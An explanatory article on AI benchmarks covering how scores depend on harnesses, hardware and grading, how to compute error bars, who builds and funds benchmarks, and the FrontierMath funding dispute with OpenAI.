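# Who builds AI benchmarks, and what their leaderboards reward

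## What is an AI benchmark, and how is a score produced?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to many AI systems to compare them. Each question or task is called an item and has an answer key, which is a reference answer or, in programming tasks, usually a set of tests that the submitted code has to pass. The score is most often the share of items that the system gets right, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to reply to prompts. The companies and groups that train and release these models are called developers.

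A score depends on the model and on decisions by the people who write the items, those who run the model on them and those who compile the ranking. These decisions are easiest to see by following a single item from its author to the leaderboard.

### From one item to a leaderboard

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how the questions are chosen. A specialist writes a question that has one known answer and that a quick web search can't settle. The question is either multiple choice or asks for a short exact answer. This format affects the score, because blind guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no short-answer questions. The organisers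 then put the question to leading models and reject it if the models answer correctly. Graduate-level reviewers comment on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approve the final set. A benchmark built this way is bound to be hard for the models used to filter the questions, so low scores at its release partly reflect the selection rule.

The specialist also supplies the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the same can happen when a question has two possible readings. Phan and colleagues opened a public review after the release to catch these problems.

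The next step is to run a model on the item using a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the model works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, looked at how widely used software packages handle GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It found that they add different instructions to the same question. One tells the model to think step by step, another also prescribes the exact wording of the last line, and a third asks only for the letter of the answer. Their default temperatures, which control the randomness in choosing each word, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with only 198 questions.

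The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to finish a task. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

A model's score also depends on the computer used for the test. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. Anthropic changed only the computing resources, such as memory, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score.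 Beyond that, the model could install large packages and run heavy test programs, and it solved tasks it had failed before. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 percentage points.

Outside evaluators often reach a model through a hosting company, which adds another source of error. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests. In its test, each of these failures counted as a wrong answer. The problem was worse for newly released models, which people want to rank quickly.

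The next step is grading. For a multiple-choice item, a short program searches the reply for the chosen letter, and it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Code is graded by whether it passes a set of tests. For free text, evaluators often use a second language model as judge, and the choice of judge can shift the score noticeably. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check such judges against human marks on a representative sample. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

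Evaluators then combine the marks into one number. Suppose a model solves an item in half of its attempts. An evaluator who averages over attempts gives it 50%. An evaluator who uses "pass@4", which gives full credit for at least one success in four attempts, gives it about 94%. Both figures are correct, but the average measures how reliable the model is, while pass@4 measures what it can do with several tries. Evaluators can also leave items out. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical problems with the rest.

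Finally, whoever compiles the leaderboard decides which scores to compare. Epoch AI combines scores from its own runs, which use consistent settings, with scores from official leaderboards and other primary sources. This seems to do little harm on GPQA, since Epoch AI found that most developers' own figures closely match its independent runs. Relying on developers' figures would be riskier for agent benchmarks, given the 15-point effect of the harness. A few leaderboards, such as Arena, have no answer key and rank models by public votes.

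### How large a lead has to be

Even with an identical harness, part of every score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For items that are simply right or wrong it is

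SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

For a comparison of two models, the errors of both scores count. If each model answered its own random sample of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to reach about 5 points to pass the conventional 5% test of significance. A lead of one point means very little: between two equally good models, one or the other would come out at least that far ahead roughly seven times in ten. The same arithmetic gives these values for other sizes of benchmark:

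| Items | Standard error at 80% | Lead needed, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| 198 | 2.8 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 2,500 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |

Models usually answer the same items, which changes the calculation. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 405. Both solve 362 and both miss 57, while A alone solves 38 and B alone solves 43. The items on which they agree don't show which model is better. The standard error of the difference comes from the other 81 items and is about √81/500, or 1.8 points instead of 2.5. B would now need a lead of 3.5 points.

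These invented numbers are typical. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same items is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Outsiders need each model's result on every item to calculate the standard error of the difference exactly, and Wang urges leaderboards to publish these results.

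Repeated runs reduce another part of the luck. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from re-answering them. Averaging K answers per item divides only the re-answering part by K. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

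The gain is largest when evaluators combine repeated runs with shared items. Wang calculates it for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The smallest significant difference between them is 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Two versions of a single model in training are more alike than the models leaderboards usually compare. For two such versions tested on SWE-bench Verified, almost all the noise came from differences between repeated answers to the same item, and by Wang's figures about 36 runs would make even a one-point difference detectable.

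How much uncertainty to report also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only the fixed set matters, the error bars are smaller because they don't have to account for chance in which questions were selected. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider population. Most people who read a leaderboard care about the wider population, because the questions they ask a model won't be the ones on the benchmark.

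The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty in a score. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss them all. Miller found that for DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the formula is unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and many agent benchmarks are that small. Long leaderboards also produce false differences by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% significance level would flag nine or ten differences on average even if all 20 models were equally good.

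Differences in harness or hardware add uncertainty that this arithmetic doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### What a precise score can still miss

A score can be statistically precise and still mislead. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started from well-cited critiques and followed their references and citations. They left out most papers that propose new benchmarks, so the review shows the range of complaints but not how common each fault is. It sorts the complaints into nine groups: poor collection and documentation of data, tests that do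 not measure what they claim to, neglect of social context, a narrow focus on English text, commercial pressure, gaming, reputations that rest on citation habits, tests that models outgrow, and risks that nobody has yet thought to test for.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model can sometimes do well on a test without that ability. One image model, for instance, did well at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays because it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

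Contamination means that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that were published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones published later. A holdout set, a group of items that developers never see, helps to detect contamination. Humanity's Last Exam keeps one to check whether a model does well only on the published questions.

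A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. By early 2025, leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a once difficult multiple-choice test of academic subjects. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, points out that saturation is not necessarily bad, since a saturated test with good construct validity may mark a task that models have mastered.

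According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer can raise a model's score on a science benchmark by training it on the multiple-choice format, without teaching it any science.

### Who acts on the scores

Developers feature benchmark scores prominently when they launch models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Developers also use benchmarks to assess whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help with cyberattacks, before they decide on safeguards and release. Companies choose which model to deploy partly by its scores, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of benchmark results.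 Investors see scores in marketing material, and journalists report them, usually without a standard error.

A benchmark score can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act provides for benchmarks to judge the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. Under the Act, benchmarks also help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and so face its heaviest duties for such models.

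## Who builds the benchmarks, and what do they choose to test?

People in companies and universities write nearly all the benchmarks that developers quote when they launch a model. Governments write almost none, although some of their laws now rely on the scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their announcements mention 231 different benchmarks. The study records where the authors of these benchmarks work:

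| Authors' workplace | All benchmarks | Published in 2025 | Published in 2025, used by Western developers | Published in 2025, used by Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% | 46.2% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.9% | 45.4% |
| Non-profit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | not given |

Industry has a larger share of the newest benchmarks, and Baack and colleagues see a shift away from independent tests. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a company can feature its own benchmark the day it is published, while a university team has to wait for developers to notice its work. The percentages are also calculated by author, so a benchmark with 50 authors counts ten times as much as one with five.

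### What developers put in an announcement

Developers rarely choose the same benchmarks. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appear for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students and appears in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth appears in only 16%. A customer who wants to compare two new models may therefore find few scores in common. Some of this variety is legitimate, because the releases include image, audio and video generators, which need different tests. The study covers only published results, so it can't show how many unfavourable ones developers left out.

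Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench presents its programming problems as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements present it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics, according to the study's classification. That count is generous, because it includes GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are all in chemistry, physics and biology. But four of the 15 contain only mathematics problems, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues also pooled the questions from the five most popular tests of general knowledge, and found that 30% were on science, 7% on law, and 3% on art and design. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or safety. Developers usually report bias and safety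 results in system cards or model cards, which are longer technical documents that fewer people read.

Published criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to deter developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came afterwards.

The study covers a single year, so it can't establish a trend. It also leaves out system cards and model cards, so it describes what developers advertise, which is less than what they test. One author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test and the other two reviewed the result, but they did not measure agreement between independent coders. This weakens the findings on mathematics and labelling more than the counts of who uses which benchmark, because those counts need little judgement.

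### A few institutions behind the common tests

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) found 6,181 papers at leading AI conferences since 2023 whose main contribution is a benchmark or something similar. Very few of these benchmarks become common standards, and those that do tend to come from the same places.

This pattern is older than today's language models. Government funders introduced benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period of lost confidence and shrinking budgets, because they wanted to see what their grants achieved. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined which datasets researchers used from 2015 to 2020, based on Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and their data. For each research task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists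 use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n the number of datasets and x̄ the average use. After a correction for small samples, G is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets reaches that value when researchers use one of them 68 times and each of the others 8 times.

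After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period, though the rise was weaker in language research. Researchers at a few elite institutions had introduced the dominant datasets. In most tasks, most papers used data created for a different task. Koch and colleagues included datasets for training as well as testing, so their results describe the field's shared data in general.

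Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, took up the question for language models. They started from a public registry of 248 benchmarks and gave each one a weight:

weight = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars).

Each benchmark is weighted by its citations and its stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to bookmark projects. The weight uses a logarithm to dampen large numbers, so a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars gets a weight of 8.6, and one with ten of each gets 3.0. The weight is split equally among the institutions of the benchmark's authors, and an institution's "authority" is the sum of its shares. The top three of 424 institutions hold about 49% of the total authority, and the first alone holds 31%. By contrast, the most productive developer in a comparable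 catalogue of models accounts for about 17% of them. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produce 83% of the benchmarks.

The 31% is uncertain because it conflicts with another figure in the same paper. Cebrian and colleagues also report the sum of the squared shares of all institutions, a standard index of concentration, as 0.042, but an institution with 31% would contribute 0.31², or 0.096, on its own. Their Gini coefficient is 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a table of checks. They also used a language model to identify the authors' workplaces, and it can make mistakes. Google, Microsoft and Stanford University have the most links to benchmarks and their authors, which is less surprising than the exact shares.

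Concentration has advantages. Koch and colleagues point out that rich institutions can afford to collect and label data, which lets poorer ones compete without building their own datasets. A widely used test also lets researchers compare their results with each other's, which they can't do with the 146 benchmarks that have a single user. The disadvantage is that a few teams can steer everyone else's research towards what they think matters.

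In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, evaluators preferred benchmarks that were already popular. A small but steady supply of new benchmarks was enough to break up the concentration of use on a few benchmarks, while making evaluators avoid overused ones had much less effect. The simulation doesn't model institutions, so it can't show what happens when the new benchmarks come from the same few places as the old ones.

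### Why short tasks with one answer dominate

In most popular benchmarks, each item states a problem, the model has what it needs to solve it, and a program marks the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can compare a model's answer with the key at almost no cost and will always give the same mark. Mathematics competitions also supply new problems and official answers every year.

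Open-ended work is far more expensive to grade than short tasks with one checkable answer. If a specialist needs half an hour to mark one business plan, marking 500 plans from each of ten models would take 2,500 hours, and a second specialist might disagree with many of the marks. With a fixed budget, an evaluator would have to use fewer items, which increases the standard error. Grading with a language model is cheaper, but its marks need checking. Benchmark builders who want precise, cheap and repeatable scores therefore have good reasons to prefer the short tasks.

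This format leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, some are confidential, and there is a deadline. Barres and colleagues distinguish this organisational difficulty from the technical difficulty of a task for which the worker already has the goal, the information and permission to act.

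The researchers divided organisational difficulty into six conditions: dependence on other people's work, scattered or conflicting information, limits on who may make decisions, timing, conflicting interests, and changes during the work. They looked for these conditions in 522 prominent benchmarks. A benchmark counted as prominent if it appeared in one of two industry indices, if its paper received an award or a featured presentation at a leading conference, or if at least two of five large developers reported scores on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper behind each benchmark and had to support every finding with a quotation.

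Only 118 of the 522 (23%) include any of the six conditions, and 81 (16%) measure how well models handle one of them. Just four require the model to use information that colleagues hold. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from real occupations, but neither includes any of the six conditions, because the model works alone and is given all the materials.

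Other people are hard to include in a test because they react differently to each model, so no two models face quite the same task. Benchmark builders often simulate people with language models, but it is unclear how closely these simulations resemble real colleagues. Leaving other people out can also be the right choice when the goal is to isolate technical ability.

Tests with organisational content do exist. Barres and colleagues examined a second group of 523 conference benchmarks that place the model in an organisation or a game, and 77% of these included at least one of the conditions. The study covers 997 benchmarks in all, 48 of which are in both groups. The gap therefore lies mainly in which benchmarks become prominent, and it is narrowing. The share of prominent benchmarks with organisational content rose from 1 in 49 among those published before 2023 to 42 in 129 in 2026. Part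 of the rise comes from the industry indices, whose recent versions favour tests of agents.

These counts are based on the papers' descriptions, so they omit any condition that a benchmark contains but its paper doesn't mention. When the authors repeated the model's coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for included conditions agreed, but labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training and test data for AI developers and would profit from demand for more elaborate tests.

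### Whose languages and knowledge count

China is now a major builder of benchmarks. Tsinghua and Peking universities are among the ten best-connected institutions in the network that Cebrian and colleagues mapped. In medicine, China builds almost as many benchmarks as the United States. *InclusionMed* (2026), a survey of 388 medical benchmarks, attributes 37% to American institutions and 32% to Chinese ones, based on the first institution listed for each.

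English appears in 88% of the 388 medical benchmarks, Chinese in about 18% and Spanish in about 4%. Institutions in China released about 124 of the benchmarks, but only about 69 benchmarks from any country include Chinese, so at least about 55 of those from China don't test it.

Chinese developers also highlight different benchmarks from Western ones. In Baack and colleagues' rankings, LiveCodeBench is first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones, while GPQA-Diamond is first in the West and eighth in China. MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU test into other languages, ranks eighth in the West and 45th in China. Translation is a cheap way to cover more languages, but it keeps the original test's choice of subjects. For example, a question about American law translated into Swahili can test whether a model understands Swahili, but not whether it knows Kenyan law.

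Details such as date formats and currencies can also favour one country's users. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that builders document these conventions, along with who wrote the items and who supplied the reference answers. Deshmukh (2026) goes further in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, a commentary for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, and calls for "evaluation sovereignty". By this she means that each country should be able to design and check tests for its own languages, laws and risks. For example, she says that Western fairness tests are poor at detecting stereotypes about caste.

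Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that the problem is one of power as well as coverage. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished five forms of oppression, and find four of them in AI benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve the same scores, but mainly rich companies can turn the improvements into products and influence.
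- **Marginalisation:** people who work on neglected languages, or who can't afford the computing power to compete, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** even skilled researchers have to accept standards of success that they had no part in setting.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's view of a good answer passes for a neutral standard.

Branford and Kraft assume that most people who build benchmarks mean well. They still call the injustice avoidable, because the most powerful companies could change the system and haven't. They answer the objection that anyone may publish a benchmark by saying that very few become standards. They answer the objection that advanced research is simply expensive by arguing that the current benchmarks define progress in a way that makes it expensive.

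Much of the paper's argument depends on its claim that developers have less reason to collect data about regions that the leading benchmarks neglect. Collecting training data costs money, and developers gain no points for knowledge that those benchmarks don't test. This is plausible, but the paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure the effect. Developers also want customers in countries whose languages are missing from the main benchmarks, which gives them a separate reason to serve those languages. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether models improve faster in a language after a prominent benchmark adds it.

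### Tests that developers write for themselves

Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that an AI developer had wholly or partly created and used to present its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. Developers can also pay others to write a test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Some in-house benchmarks become shared standards. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published, is the eighth most popular benchmark in the study, and Chinese developers quote it too. Because the questions are public, competitors can run the benchmark and critics can check it for mistakes.

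Outsiders can do much less with an unpublished test. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it published a table comparing them with other leading models on benchmarks it chose, along with several results from its own trials. In one trial, the models played the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for keeping notes. Anthropic reported that the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Readers can learn little from this ratio without the scores, since gains of 3% and 1% would give the same ratio as gains of 60% and 20%.

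The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises the models' hacking skills using results from Anthropic's "internal evaluation suite". But developers sometimes invite outsiders to check their conclusions. Anthropic also cites tests by METR, an independent evaluator, when assessing how much the models speed up AI research.

A company's internal version of a benchmark can differ from the original. Anthropic (2026) corrected the Fable 5 system card because it misdescribed the company's internal version of the BenchCAD benchmark. The card mentioned a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores, so a reader who tried to reproduce them from the description would have used the wrong rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that independent evaluators couldn't try to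 reproduce the scores for Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public.

There is still a good case for letting developers write tests. They know best where their most advanced models fail, because they see the failures first and can try draft questions on models nobody else has. Humanity's Last Exam could filter its questions only with models its builders had access to, so a test from outside may be too easy for the next model by the time it appears. Developers can also afford specialist authors, and they learn from customers which tasks matter in practice. Keeping the items secret also reduces the risk of contamination.

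This expertise is a reason to let developers write test items, but it doesn't make them neutral judges of which results to publish. A company that knows where its model fails can leave those tests out of an announcement. Its choice of items can also distort comparisons. If a developer picks items because its current model fails them, that model will look weak beside its competitors. The developer's next model can then look better than it is, since it may have been trained to fix those failures.

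## Who pays for benchmarks, and does the money matter?

Even when outsiders write a benchmark, a developer may have paid for it. Expert questions are expensive. Epoch AI advertised fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 before any spending on staff and checking. Most of the money for benchmarks comes from five groups, which get different things in return:

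| Who pays | Example | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath | Ownership, early access to the problems, a hard test to quote at a launch |
| Foundations | Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI | Public information about AI progress and some influence over what gets measured |
| Governments | The EU AI Office hired Epoch AI as a consultant | Expertise for writing and enforcing rules |
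| Universities | Academics write benchmarks as part of their research | Papers, citations and a better chance of grants |
| Data-labelling companies | Scale AI co-produced Humanity's Last Exam | Publicity among the developers who buy its training data |

Epoch AI takes money from several of these groups. According to its *Funders*, its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given about $47.8 million since June 2022. Only $70,000 of that was earmarked for FrontierMath. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all paid Epoch AI for particular projects. Epoch AI says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it doesn't publish what each company paid, so outsiders can't calculate the developers' share.

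Coefficient Giving also funds the wider field. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* puts the funder's 2024 grants for technical AI safety at $28 million, including about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks. That page is an automated fact-check and relies on a single tally here. Governments pay for some of the tools that evaluators use. For example, Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with Inspect, free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

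Philanthropic donors can have ties to AI developers too. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in 2025, were both early investors in Anthropic. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Still, a donor who makes a general grant has much less control over a particular test than a customer who orders one under contract.

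### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep as a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run most of the benchmark on its own models whenever it liked.

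The contract also barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public without its permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen them.

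Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the discussion site LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them and didn't say which company. Epoch AI had also asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email the problems, so many of them were protecting the problems from leaks without knowing that an AI developer already had them.

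Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The AI critic Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on them "directly or indirectly".

A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark's problems can still test many versions of a model on them and keep the methods that raise the score. The model never learns an answer, but the developer gets a precise guide for its research that its competitors lack.

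Besiroglu had also written as if the holdout set already existed, but Epoch AI clarified that it was still being finished. The economist Paul Romer objected to the delay and also pointed out, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, that OpenAI would own and see the holdout questions, and only the solutions would be secret. This is a weakness because a developer that has a question can hire mathematicians to solve it or write practice problems on the same subject.

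### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the version that customers could use, which solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness than Epoch AI did, or let the model compute for longer. It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap in scores if the larger set includes the original 180. A model that solved a quarter of those, or 45 problems, would score 15.5% on the set of 290 even if it failed every added problem.

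The models differed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. OpenAI's December chart also had a darker bar at about 7%, probably the score for a single attempt, but headlines reported the 25%.

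OpenAI had thus advertised a result that customers couldn't get from the product they later received. The lower score is evidence that the released model hadn't memorised the answers, because OpenAI had most of the solutions and a model that had learned them would have scored far more than 10%.

### What the held-out problems show

A conflict of interest exists when someone who can influence a test gains from a particular result. The conflict is a good reason to check the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The best check on FrontierMath is to compare an OpenAI model's scores on the problems OpenAI has with its scores on the problems OpenAI doesn't have.

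Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* contains this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, with problems from undergraduate level upwards, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI completely withheld 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, which answers Romer's objection for that tier.

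| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In Tiers 1–3 the model did 10 points better where OpenAI had the solutions. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 0.075,

or 7.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 7% for a split at least this unlikely if access made no difference. Neither gap reaches the conventional 5% level.

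These results make a large advantage from access unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI would miss a true advantage of 10 points about three times in four. The comparison also can't detect a benefit that extends to every problem, such as OpenAI using FrontierMath to choose better training methods.

### New terms and a corrected Tier 4

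After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a later collection of unsolved research problems, which Epoch AI offered on different terms. The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant. Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but has committed to offering access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI became a paying partner in this project too, but no sponsor can get the answers in advance because nobody knew them when Epoch AI released the problems.

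The original FrontierMath also had errors in many of its problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers, and in the other, the question was faulty. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for an audit of FrontierMath's data the same year, so a sponsor's money can also help repair a test.

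The revised version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, two of them public. Scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable, because a model may now get credit for an answer that didn't match the old key.

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on the old Tier 4. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had saturated the tier. Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. Later that month, it solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

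OpenAI's access to Tier 4 can't explain a score this high. Epoch AI had withheld 20 problems, and the revision deleted seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 withheld problems should remain unless Epoch AI has since shared them. If Astra missed only one problem in the tier, it solved at least 12 of the withheld ones.

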